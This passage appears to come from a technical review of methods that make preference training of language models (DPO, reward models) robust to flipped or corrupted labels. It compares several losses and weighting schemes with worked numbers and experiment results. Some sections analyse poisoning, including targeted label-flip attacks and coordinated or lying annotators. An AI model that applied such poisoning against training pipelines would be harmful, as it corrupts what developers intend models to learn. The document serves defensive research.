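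The coverage condition is demanding. For single answers, it requires the average squared feature difference to be at least 5ε in every direction. If a feature differs by one unit in only 20 of 10,000 pairs, that average is 0.002, so ε can be at most 0.0004. The guarantee then covers at most four corrupted comparisons in the whole dataset. In the earlier example, five flips were enough to erase a preference about such a feature.

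Under a weaker condition, in which the data need to cover only the best policies and the alternatives to them, the proven bound on the error grows as √ε. At ε = 1%, √ε is 10%, and cutting the corruption to a quarter only halves the bound. Nika and colleagues say nobody knows whether a better method could restore a bound proportional to ε, because the existing lower bounds assume full coverage.

Some of the damage comes from giving every comparison the same weight. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers a learner that collects feedback over K rounds and fits all of it by unweighted least squares. If the corruption adds up to ω over those rounds, the total loss in the worst case is at least of the order of ω√K, up to a maximum of order K. With 10,000 rounds and ω = 10, that is about 1,000, or 100 times the corruption. The factor of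 √K comes from the unweighted fit, and researchers have developed regressions that avoid it by weighting feedback according to its uncertainty. The proof covers least squares with feedback that arrives over time, so it does not directly establish the same factor for a logistic loss on a fixed dataset.

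## Writing label errors into the likelihood

Maximum likelihood can cope with wrong labels if the model of the annotator allows for them. With a uniform flip rate of ε, a recorded label with reward gap z has the probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)

Christiano and colleagues' error floor is this formula with ε = 0.05. Several newer fixes start from the same formula and differ mainly in whether they use one value of ε or many, and in how the developer obtains ε.

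### The error floor as a loss

Taking the negative logarithm gives the error-floor loss:

−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z))

The probability in the brackets never falls below ε, so the loss never exceeds −log ε, which is 3.0 when ε = 0.05. A label's pull becomes

σ(−z) × (1 − 2ε)σ(z) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z))

The first factor, σ(−z), is the pull under the plain loss. If inattentive annotators click at random, the rest of the expression is the probability that the annotator was paying attention, given the label. At z = −5 and ε = 0.05, this probability is 0.108, which reduces the pull from 0.99 to 0.11. For this ε, the pull peaks at 0.63, when the model scores the rejected response about 1.5 points higher than the preferred one, and falls towards zero on either side.

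The gradient from a correct label that contradicts a wrong model shrinks by the same factor, so at this gap it takes about nine such labels to match the gradient that one gave before. The risk is smaller early in training, when the gaps are near 0 and every label's gradient has a magnitude of about 0.45.

With the right ε and enough data, the error-floor loss has its minimum at the true gaps, which removes the shrinkage that uniform flips cause. With the wrong ε it can do harm. Suppose 85% of the labels for some kind of pair favour one answer. The fitted gap depends heavily on the assumed flip rate:

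| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.73 |
| 5% | 2.08 |
| 10% | 2.71 |
| 14% | 4.26 |
| 15% or more | infinite |

If the true flip rate is 5%, ignoring flips makes the estimated reward gap about a sixth too small, while assuming a rate of 14% makes it twice as large as it should be. A developer who is unsure of the rate should therefore guess low.

### Label smoothing and its opposite

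Label smoothing gives a weight of 1 − ε to the recorded preference and ε to its reverse. Since flipping a label adds exactly z to its loss,

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the DPO version, called conservative DPO, to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. They show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the error-floor loss. The two are equal at a gap of 0, but at a gap of −10 with ε = 0.05, the smoothed loss is 9.5 and the error-floor loss is 3.0. Smoothing therefore does very little to reduce the influence of implausible labels. It does limit confidence, because the pull σ(−z) − ε turns negative once the gap z passes log((1 − ε) / ε), or 2.9 in this example.

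That limit may help against memorised labels, but it makes shrinkage worse. Uniform flips at rate ε already add εz to the average loss. Smoothing at the same rate raises this term to 2ε(1 − ε)z, as if the labels had been flipped a second time. With 10% flips, smoothing gives the same fit as the plain loss would with 18% flips.

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a correction with the opposite sign, which they call robust DPO:

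((1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z) − εz / (1 − 2ε)

To see why it works, write c for ε / (1 − 2ε) and measure z in the honest direction. A correct label costs ℓ(z) − cz. A flipped one costs ℓ(−z) + cz, which equals ℓ(z) + z + cz. The average over flips is

(1 − ε)(ℓ(z) − cz) + ε(ℓ(z) + z + cz) = ℓ(z) + εz − (1 − 2ε)cz = ℓ(z)

so the correction cancels the effect of the flips and leaves the clean loss. The table compares the pulls of the four losses at ε = 0.05.

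| Reward gap | Plain | Error floor | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

Robust DPO raises the pull of every label by the same amount, including the flipped ones. It works only on average, because it relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones. For a single comparison, the standard deviation of the loss over possible flips is about 0.4z at a flip rate of 10% and 2.4z at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that robust DPO needs 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data, which is also the factor in Im and Li's analysis.

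The robust loss also has no lower bound, because −cz keeps falling as the gap grows. At ε = 0.4, a gap of 100 gives a loss of −200. When similar pairs have many labels, the dissenting ones keep the gap finite, but only if the recorded share of wins is below 1 − ε. A pair with one label has a recorded share of 100%, so a network flexible enough to treat each pair separately can keep lowering the loss without limit, and the pull never drops below c. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded weights. In practice, something else has to limit the gaps, such as a penalty or a short training run.

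Chowdhury and colleagues object that the error-floor loss is biased, since its average over flips differs from the clean loss. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the location of the minimum matters more than the value of the loss. If the network can represent the true gaps, the error-floor loss and the unbiased loss both have their minimum there. If it can't, only the unbiased loss gives the same best fit as clean labels.

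In their main experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels and scored the results. Plain DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the plain loss scored 0.78, smoothing 0.87 and the robust loss 0.94. Smoothing therefore hurt in DPO but helped with a separate reward model. At ε = 0.4, smoothing should shrink small reward gaps to 4% of their true size, compared with 20% for the plain loss. That would matter more in DPO, where the gaps directly set the policy's probabilities.

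A later test on more varied text agrees with the algebra. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback and gave robust DPO and conservative DPO the true flip rate. With 30% of the labels flipped, plain DPO won 34.5% of contests against DPO trained on the original labels, robust DPO won 40.0%, and conservative DPO won 29.9%. Conservative DPO also did worse than plain DPO with 10% and 20% of the labels flipped.

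### A flip rate for each pair

Errors are probably more common on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair its own ε in a method called flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). A logistic regression predicts ε from six features of the pair: the average and the absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the language model, and of their implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model, both with the error-floor loss.

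When the predicted ε exceeds one half, the label's pull reverses, so training favours the answer that the annotator rejected. For example, at a gap of 0 and an ε of 0.8, the pull is −0.30.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped pairs chosen by a randomly initialised rule based on the same kinds of features. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on the altered data. The table gives its accuracy on unaltered test pairs.

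| Dataset and flip rate | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden, 20% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH_Golden, 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy as the flip rate doubled, and the same was true with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. This is good evidence that a method can undo flips that follow a simple pattern. But the pattern was unusually easy to find, because the simulation flipped every pair whose predicted flip probability exceeded 0.8 and no others, so a rule on the features could separate flipped pairs from correct ones perfectly. Reversed labels are also easier to recognise in HH_Golden because its preferred and rejected answers come from clearly different distributions. Xu and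 colleagues did make the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features.

FA-DPO improved the generated answers less on UltraFeedback. With 40% of the labels flipped, Pythia-1B beat the model it started from 69.8% of the time after FA-DPO and 64.4% after plain DPO, even though plain DPO's accuracy was close to chance. Plain DPO's win rate without flips was 67.0%, so the flips barely changed this measure.

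FA-DPO's features don't change when the two answers swap places, so it can't represent errors that depend on which answer is better. For example, an annotator who favours long answers makes mistakes only when the shorter answer is better. The regression can learn that pairs with very different lengths are unreliable, but it has to assign the same ε whether the label favours the long answer or the short one.

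The theory does not cover the real situation, in which training has to estimate the preferences and the flip probabilities from the same labels. One theorem shows that the fitted preferences are correct if the flip probabilities are correct, and another shows that the estimates of the flip probabilities converge if the language model already predicts the honest preferences correctly. In practice, the order of training matters. With 20% flips on HH_Golden, accuracy was 97% to 99% when the flip model had a warm-up phase and 77% to 85% when it did not.

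### A reliability for each annotator

Where a dataset records who gave each label, the flip rate can belong to the annotator. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give annotator k a reliability η, the probability that a label from k is correct, and estimate it by expectation-maximization. This is a standard procedure that alternates between guessing hidden facts and refitting the model to the guesses. Here the hidden fact is whether each label is correct. Given the current reward gap, the probability that it is correct is

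w = ησ(z) / (ησ(z) + (1 − η)σ(−z))

The language model then trains on the loss wℓ(z) + (1 − w)ℓ(−z), and each annotator's new reliability is the average of w over their labels. By the flip identity, this loss equals ℓ(z) + (1 − w)z. This is label smoothing with a separate rate, 1 − w, for each comparison, and the rate rises when the model's prediction contradicts the label.

With η = 0.9, a label with a gap of −5 has a w of 0.057 and a pull of 0.05. The error-floor loss with ε = 0.1 gives exactly the same pull, and the two agree at every gap if one recalculates w before each step. RE-PO differs from the error-floor loss in that it also estimates the flip rate.

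Cao and colleagues ran their main experiments on data based on UltraFeedback, without adding any label flips. The data don't identify annotators, so they treated all labels as one person's, with an initial reliability of 0.9. For the DPO version, this amounts to a single adjustable error floor. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. Label smoothing reached 29.7% and 41.3%, and robust DPO reached 28.1% and 37.3%.

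Mistral's 7-point gain depends on the starting value of the reliability estimate. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate was between 30.9% and 31.4%, a gain of about 2 to 3 points. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliability from any starting point, but the proof assumes that the language model's probabilities already match the honest ones. If the settings were chosen on this benchmark, the 7 points also overstate the gain a developer could expect elsewhere.

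MultiPref is a better test of the idea because it records the labels of 227 annotators separately. RE-PO raised the adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama, and the gains were similar with a different judge. It assigned most annotators a reliability close to 1, but some a much lower one.

Those low scores show only that the annotators disagreed with the model. Some of them may have been careless, and others may have had different standards or known more. Jha found that language model judges on MultiPref agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts. RE-PO also uses a language model to assess the labels, so it could give the experts lower scores.

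Individual examples are more reassuring. In one UltraFeedback prompt, the model had to classify a text by giving a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The answer labelled as preferred gave the right number and then a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. The rejected answer gave the same number with a one-line explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that this label was correct, which seems reasonable.

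### A weight for each comparison

Luo and colleagues give every comparison its own unknown reliability w, so that the probability of the recorded label is wσ(z) + (1 − w)σ(−z). Without some restriction on these weights, any reward function with large gaps could fit the data perfectly, because w could be set to 0 wherever the function disagreed with a label.

Reliability-Weighted DPO prevents this by penalizing weights below 1. The penalty rises as w falls but eventually levels off, so fully reversing a label incurs a fixed penalty. Reversing a label that the model contradicts by 6 points lowers the loss by 6 before the penalty, which may be enough to outweigh it, but reversing one that the model contradicts by half a point doesn't lower the loss enough. Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit with all weights at 1, then alternates between updating the weights and refitting the policy. Labels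 that the model agrees with, or contradicts only mildly, keep their full weight.

Luo and colleagues first tested the method on simulated comparisons with a reward that was linear in the features. They corrupted the labels with random flips, flips tied to a feature unrelated to quality, and flips confined to obvious pairs. In the table, "Total error" is the distance between the fitted and true weights divided by the length of the true weights. The other columns give the angle between the two weight vectors.

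| Method | Random flips, total error | Random flips, angle | Feature-tied flips, angle | Obvious-pair flips, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic loss | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.591 | 0.150 |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.592 | 0.147 |
| Error floor | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.571 | 0.093 |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.566 | 0.092 |
| Plain loss, true labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.078 |

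Robust DPO cut the total error by a third but did not improve the angle, so it corrected only the scale of the rewards. When the flips fell on obvious pairs, the error floor removed about four fifths of the avoidable error in the angle. Reliability-Weighted DPO did only slightly better, despite having a separate weight for every comparison. When the flips followed an irrelevant feature, it removed just 6% of the avoidable error. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Luo and colleagues tuned every method on validation data without flips, which developers rarely have.

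Unlike a single floor, individual weights can be used to find suspicious labels for someone to check. In the simulation with flips on obvious pairs, the method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and under 1% of the correct ones. With the language model, it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones.

Even so, the language model's win rate against DPO trained on the original labels was 53.4% with 10% flips, 53.7% with 20% and 55.1% with 30%. Finding the flipped labels can't be the main reason, because the win rate was already 52.8% when Luo and colleagues flipped nothing. A rival method, PLC-DPO, averaged 54.0% across the three flip rates, compared with 54.1% for Reliability-Weighted DPO, even though PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Both methods seem to improve DPO mostly by some means other than identifying errors.

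No method can reliably identify flipped labels on close pairs. Luo and colleagues consider the most favourable case, in which the true reward gap d is known and a label is equally likely to be flipped or correct. Even then, the best possible guess from one label is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 12% at a gap of 2. Confidently identifying every flip among n comparisons requires gaps somewhat larger than log n, which is about 10 for a dataset of 20,000. Close pairs also determine the scale of the rewards, so undetected flips there bias the scale whatever the method.

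### Where the flip rate comes from

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the flip rate ε is known and suggest tuning it by cross-validation. But held-out labels contain flips too. The plain loss on those labels is lowest for a model that matches the recorded shares, so using it to choose ε favours no correction. The robust loss is also unsuitable, because a larger ε can push it further below zero. The error-floor loss can be compared across flip rates because it always measures the probability of the labels that annotators actually gave.

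Even then, most comparisons say little about ε. Suppose the reward is one feature with a weight of 1, and 10% of labels are flipped. A model with no flips and a weight of 0.73 predicts almost the same data unless the pairs are obvious:

| Difference in the feature | Share of wins, weight 1 and 10% flips | Share of wins, weight 0.73 and no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 81.2% |
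| 6 | 89.8% | 98.8% |

Only pairs in which one answer is obviously better clearly separate the two explanations. The estimated error rate also depends on the assumption that honest choices follow a logistic curve. If a tenth of annotators sincerely prefer the other answer, the share of wins levels off at 90% even when no one makes a mistake.

Replacing ε with 1 − ε and reversing the sign of every reward leaves the probability of every label unchanged. No amount of data can therefore distinguish 10% flips from 90% flips with the opposite preferences. Luo and colleagues point out the same symmetry in their model and resolve it by starting from the DPO fit and penalizing reversals, which amounts to assuming that most labels are reliable.

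A coordinated minority can break that assumption. Suppose every pair has a true reward gap of 1, and 40% of annotators always choose the worse answer. The honest 60% choose the better answer 73% of the time, so the better answer gets only 44% of all labels. A method that estimates each annotator's reliability can explain these labels in two ways with equal likelihood. Either the dishonest annotators are always wrong and the honest ones are right 73% of the time, or the dishonest ones are always right and the honest ones are right 27% of the time. If training starts with the same above-chance reliability for every annotator, it will reach the second explanation, because that one agrees with the majority of labels. The method will then count the honest annotators' labels as evidence for the answers they rejected.

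An annotator who lies on 5% of pairs, all about one product, gets an estimated reliability of about 0.95. RE-PO then gives the false labels nearly full weight if the model does not strongly favour either response in those pairs.

Annotators can share a bias without coordinating. Suppose honest preferences depend only on accuracy, but annotators always choose the answer with the higher sum of accuracy and length. If differences in the two features are equally likely to point in any direction, this reverses a quarter of the labels. Yet a reward equal to accuracy plus length fits every label. An ordinary DPO fit will learn that reward, and a method that flags labels contradicting the fit will flag none. Luo and colleagues describe this kind of failure and conclude that their method stays near the wrong reward if it starts there.

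Outside evidence from checks with known answers, repeated labels or a few trusted annotators can help with both problems. Trusted comparisons could also provide the initial fit, which for Reliability-Weighted DPO needs only a roughly correct direction.

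## Limiting the influence of single comparisons

Corrections built into the likelihood depend on a flip rate, which the labels often contain too little information to estimate. Other methods avoid estimating it by changing the loss, leaving out some comparisons, or ranking answers without a curve that links rewards to probabilities.

### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same number K for every reward gap z. Nishimori and colleagues apply such losses to reward models and to DPO. One of them is the sigmoid loss, σ(−z), which equals the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. Its K is 1. With a flip rate of ε, the average loss on a pair is

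(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z))

= (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

Uniform flips at a rate ε below one half only rescale the expected sigmoid loss and add a constant. The rewards that best fit the clean labels therefore also best fit the flipped ones, and training doesn't require knowing ε. For the logistic loss, the sum ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is not constant but rises from 1.4 at a gap of 0 to 5.0 at a gap of 5. In the earlier example with two features, minimizing the logistic loss under 10% uniform flips misordered half of the pairs, while the sigmoid loss was still lowest for large weights that order every pair correctly.

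Under a symmetric loss, a correct label and a flipped label on the same pair produce gradients of equal size and opposite sign, so the reward gap moves in the direction of the majority label. Under the sigmoid loss, both gradients also shrink as the gap grows. When the model scores the rejected response 5 points above the preferred one, the gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.007 under the sigmoid loss, compared with 0.11 under the error-floor loss with ε = 0.05 and 0.99 under the plain logistic loss.

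The sigmoid loss also reduces the influence of correct labels when the model is badly wrong. If the model wrongly prefers confident but false proofs by 5 points, the gradient from a correct label is about 150 times smaller than under the logistic loss. Training can stall in such flat regions because the sigmoid loss is not convex. A symmetric loss, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K, can be convex only if it is a straight line, because any upward curve at z requires a downward curve at −z. The straight line 1 − z, called the unhinged loss, has no minimum, so something else has to limit the rewards.

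The reward gap also no longer indicates the probability that annotators prefer one response to another. If 70% of labels favour A, the average sigmoid loss is 0.3 + 0.4σ(−z), which keeps falling as the gap z grows. The same happens at 51% and at 99%, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops, not on how much annotators agree.

If the sizes of the reward gaps aren't meaningful, the model can't compare two answers through a chain of others. For example, the four answers might have true rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0, with annotators comparing only 6 with 0, 4 with 2, and 2 with 0. On clean labels, a model trained with the logistic loss learns that answer 6 is 6 above answer 0. It also learns the two gaps of 2 that put answer 4 only 4 above answer 0, so it correctly ranks answer 4 below answer 6. The sigmoid loss fits the comparisons equally well whichever of those two answers ranks higher.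 Nishimori and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that annotators compare each possible pair at least some of the time.

### Lopsided flips and correct orderings

Flips that depend on an answer's position act like uniform flips if annotators see the answers in random order. In their proof, Nishimori and colleagues shuffle the order within every pair. This leaves the loss unchanged, because swapping two answers changes the sign of the gap and also reverses the label. In their example, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and the labels on those pairs never flip. Half of the labels on the other pairs flip, so the average flip rate is 10%.

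If annotators saw every pair in a fixed order, however, a fifth of the pairs in this illustration would have a flip rate of 50%, and shuffling them later could not restore the information in their labels. In general, flips multiply each pair's symmetric loss by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the pair's flip rate. A pair with a 40% flip rate therefore counts a fifth as much as a clean one, and a pair with a rate above 50% counts in favour of the wrong answer.

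A correct ordering is enough to improve the language model, because the best policy raises the probability of answers whose fitted reward is above some level and lowers it for those below. The theorem guarantees that the policy beats the reference only with unlimited data, and it doesn't specify by how much.

Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. They trained a small network for 100 passes over 10,000 comparisons. The table shows its accuracy on test pairs with unflipped labels.

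| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp (a straight slope between two flat ends) | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The model trained with the logistic loss lost 9 points at a flip rate of 10%, whereas Wu's DeBERTa model lost less than 1 point after a single pass through the training data. The larger drop probably came from memorising the flipped labels, since uniform flips alone should rarely change the order that a flexible network learns. If so, the experiment mainly shows that the sigmoid and ramp losses resist memorisation, a benefit that the theory does not cover.

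The gains were smaller when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained for one pass on 20,000 comparisons. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, answers from the model trained with the sigmoid loss beat a reference answer 60.7% of the time, against 55.5% for plain DPO. But the sigmoid loss already led by 3.0 points without any added flips, so the flips account for only 2.2 points of the difference. (Part of the initial lead could still come from robustness to errors already in the data.)

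Robust DPO did no better than plain DPO in this test, even with the true flip rate. But the paper's appendix prints robust DPO's correction with the wrong sign, which would turn the method into a form of label smoothing. If the code has the same error, we can learn little about robust DPO from this test.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Symmetric losses fit the majority label, so they don't protect against an attacker who reverses most of the labels on chosen pairs. To defend DPO, Yang and colleagues propose Trim-K, which removes the K pairs whose answers have the largest feature differences before training starts, because flips on those pairs could shift the gradient most. Flipping a label doesn't change the size of the difference, so an attacker can't use flips to hide a pair, and the method doesn't need to identify which labels are false.

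Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair ranked j-th among the top K a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − j) / τ)

With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top pair has a weight of 0.09 and a pair halfway down the group has a weight of 0.30. Pairs outside the group keep a weight of 1.

The guarantee for Trim-K holds for every possible set of up to K flips among N pairs. It compares the gradient after trimming with the gradient of DPO on the full, clean data, and limits the difference to

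B + Kδ / (N − K)

The second term is the effect of flips on the remaining pairs, where δ is the largest shift one such flip could cause. B is the bias from removing honest comparisons, which is present even without an attack. It is at most (Kδ + S) / N, where S is the sum of the shifts that flips on the removed pairs could have caused. Yang and colleagues use this to limit how far the policy can drift if the policy is log-linear and its weights stay within a fixed distance of where they started.

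Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pairs could each shift the total gradient by 2, and the others by 0.5. Without any defence, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by at most 0.020. Trimming cuts the attacker's share to 0.005 but adds a bias B of up to 0.025, so the limit on the total rises to 0.030. Trimming always gives a worse limit, because the limit on B already includes S / N, the limit for an undefended fit. Trimming helps only if the actual bias is much smaller than its limit, which requires the removed pairs to have nearly the same average gradient as the rest.

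Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from SHP, a dataset built from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. The policy was linear in fixed text features. The table shows the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a policy trained by DPO on the clean labels, so lower is better. The "penalty" keeps the weights close to those of the reference policy.

| Method | Random flips | Flips on the largest differences | Targeted attack |
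|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K worked best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 came from losing those pairs, and it was the same when Trim-K removed them from clean data. Soft-Trim-K caused a divergence of only 0.007 on clean data.

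The targeted attack used flips that together pushed the policy towards a particular wrong policy, and Trim-K removed only 42% of them. Trim-K lowered the flip rate from 30% to 25%, but it also removed about 28,000 unflipped comparisons with large effects, and the policy ended up further from the clean one than without trimming. Most of the benefit here came from the penalty, and trimming added only a little. Robust DPO did best against random flips and worst against the targeted attack because it increases the influence of every label, which helps only if the flips are independent of the pairs.

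Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a 30% flip rate is extreme for an attack. When they repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of three datasets with 5% flips, both trimming methods with the penalty did worse than plain DPO on all three. K is also hard to choose. In a test with 20% flips, they tuned it using a policy trained on clean labels, which a real developer would not have. Without the penalty, the best tested value of K was zero in 16 of 18 runs.

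### Leaving out labels that conflict with similar answers

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, which, unlike Trim-K, uses the labels to select what to remove. SelectiveRM trains on single answers, each labelled good or bad, so it replaces both the Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss on pairs.

Optimal transport is a way of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. SelectiveRM matches the recorded labels to the model's predictions. The cost of matching the label of answer i to the prediction for answer j is

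(distance between the two answers)² + (loss of prediction j on label i)

A label is easy to match if the model's prediction for that answer, or for a very similar one, agrees with it. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share κ, leaves out the labels that are hardest to match, and updates the network on the rest. It then repeats the matching with the new predictions.

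Suppose a batch contains five nearly identical answers, four labelled "good" and one labelled "bad", and the model gives each an 80% probability of being good. Each "good" label has a loss of 0.22, and the "bad" label has a loss of 1.61. With κ = 0.8, further training ignores the "bad" label and pushes the prediction towards 100%.

Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and trained a small network on features from an existing reward model. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test labels.

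| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best of 15 rival methods | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Selection by loss alone | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Selecting by loss alone, without the distance between answers, achieved roughly 85% to 90% of the improvement. The result is therefore good evidence for leaving out labels that fit badly, but weaker evidence that comparing similar answers adds much. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models for safety. On 2,000 attempts to elicit harmful answers, the share of safe responses from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 72.7% to 74.5%, which could easily be due to chance. The share rose more on a test of toxic requests, from 21.7% to 26.8%.

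Setting κ requires an estimate of the error rate, which Pan and colleagues obtain from Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels contradicting a model's confident predictions. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which are implausibly high as flip rates. The HH-RLHF count covers 321,600 answers, exactly twice the 160,800 training comparisons, so the two answers in each pair were apparently labelled separately. A good answer that lost to a better one then looks mislabelled, although the annotator made no mistake. Setting κ from these estimates would discard many correct labels.

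Pan and colleagues acknowledge that corrupted labels can also follow a consistent pattern. If most annotators reward confident but false proofs, the false labels agree with one another and the correct ones are hard for the reward model to fit.

### Ranking without a logistic curve

The simplest alternative to fitting rewards is to count how many comparisons each answer wins. A flipped label then moves one win from one answer to the other, however obvious the pair was. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that counting finds the best k of n items almost certainly if the average win rates of the k-th item and the next differ by at least

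8 × √(log n / m)

where m is the average number of comparisons per item. The probabilities behind the labels can take any form. No method can reliably succeed in all cases if the difference is less than about a 56th of this.

The theorem requires every pair to be equally likely to be compared. If an answer with a reward of 4 is only compared with one with a reward of 6, it wins 12% of the time, while an answer with a reward of 2 that is only compared with one with a reward of 0 wins 88% of the time. Counting wins then ranks the worse answer first, even with no false labels. An attacker who controls the comparison distribution can cause the same error.

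Shah and Wainwright also simulated 500 items with some unusual preferences, such as one item that beat the best quarter and lost to everything else, or two groups of people with opposite tastes. Counting always found the best 125 when its condition held, while Spectral MLE, a rival method based on the Bradley-Terry model, often failed. Every pair had the same number of comparisons, and in that case an exact maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley-Terry model also ranks items by their wins. The failures must therefore come from the Spectral MLE algorithm, which makes them weaker evidence against the model.

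The maximum-score estimator handles uneven comparisons better. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, look for the order that agrees with the most recorded comparisons. They allow annotators to differ in reliability, but assume that each one is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. The share of misordered pairs then approaches zero as the number of annotators grows, if the data cover all pairs well enough.

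The earlier answers A, B and C show where the two methods differ. When 40% of the labels on A's pairs flipped, A kept a narrow majority over both B and C, while B still beat C easily. Counting puts B first, as the logistic fit did, but the maximum-score order is A, B, C, which agrees with the majority on every pair.

Neither method is robust to flips that reverse the majority on an important pair. If every label on A against C flips, counting gives the order (C, B, A). The orders (B, C, A) and (C, A, B) tie for the maximum score, and both put the worst answer above the best. Zhang and Chen use an approximate search because finding the maximum-score order exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently for long lists.

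For reward modelling, the bigger problem is that both methods rank a fixed list, so they can't score an answer that nobody has compared. The answers in the data usually appear in only one comparison. Counting then gives each winner one win and each loser none, and every order that puts each winner above its own loser has the maximum score.

Scoring new answers requires a reward function instead of an order. One could in principle train a network to agree with as many labels as possible, but the number of agreements has no useful gradient. The sigmoid loss is a smooth substitute, because when the gap between the two answers' rewards is large, the loss is close to 0 if the model agrees with the label and close to 1 if it doesn't. A reward model trained with this loss is therefore an approximate maximum-score estimator. The argument by Sun and colleagues that order matters more than probabilities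 also supports this approach.

### What happens to honest minorities

The sigmoid loss treats sincere minority preferences exactly as it would treat flipped labels. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B. With the logistic loss, the reward gap settles at 0.85. If β = 1 and the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, the trained policy then gives B 30% of the time. With the sigmoid loss, the gap keeps growing, and by the time it reaches 5, the policy gives B 0.7% of the time.

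SelectiveRM goes further by removing dissenting labels from training. It also assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores, which is risky for expert judgements. Two proofs may differ in a single line, and if the network has not yet learned why that line matters, the label from the one annotator who noticed the error will be among the hardest to match. The filter of Datar and colleagues has a related weakness, since voters far from the median may simply have different tastes.

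Trim-K treats the majority and minority on any given pair equally, because it removes both sides' labels together. However, it can remove most of the evidence on a whole subject. A refusal and a full answer usually differ a great deal, so comparisons about when to refuse are likely to be among the first it removes.

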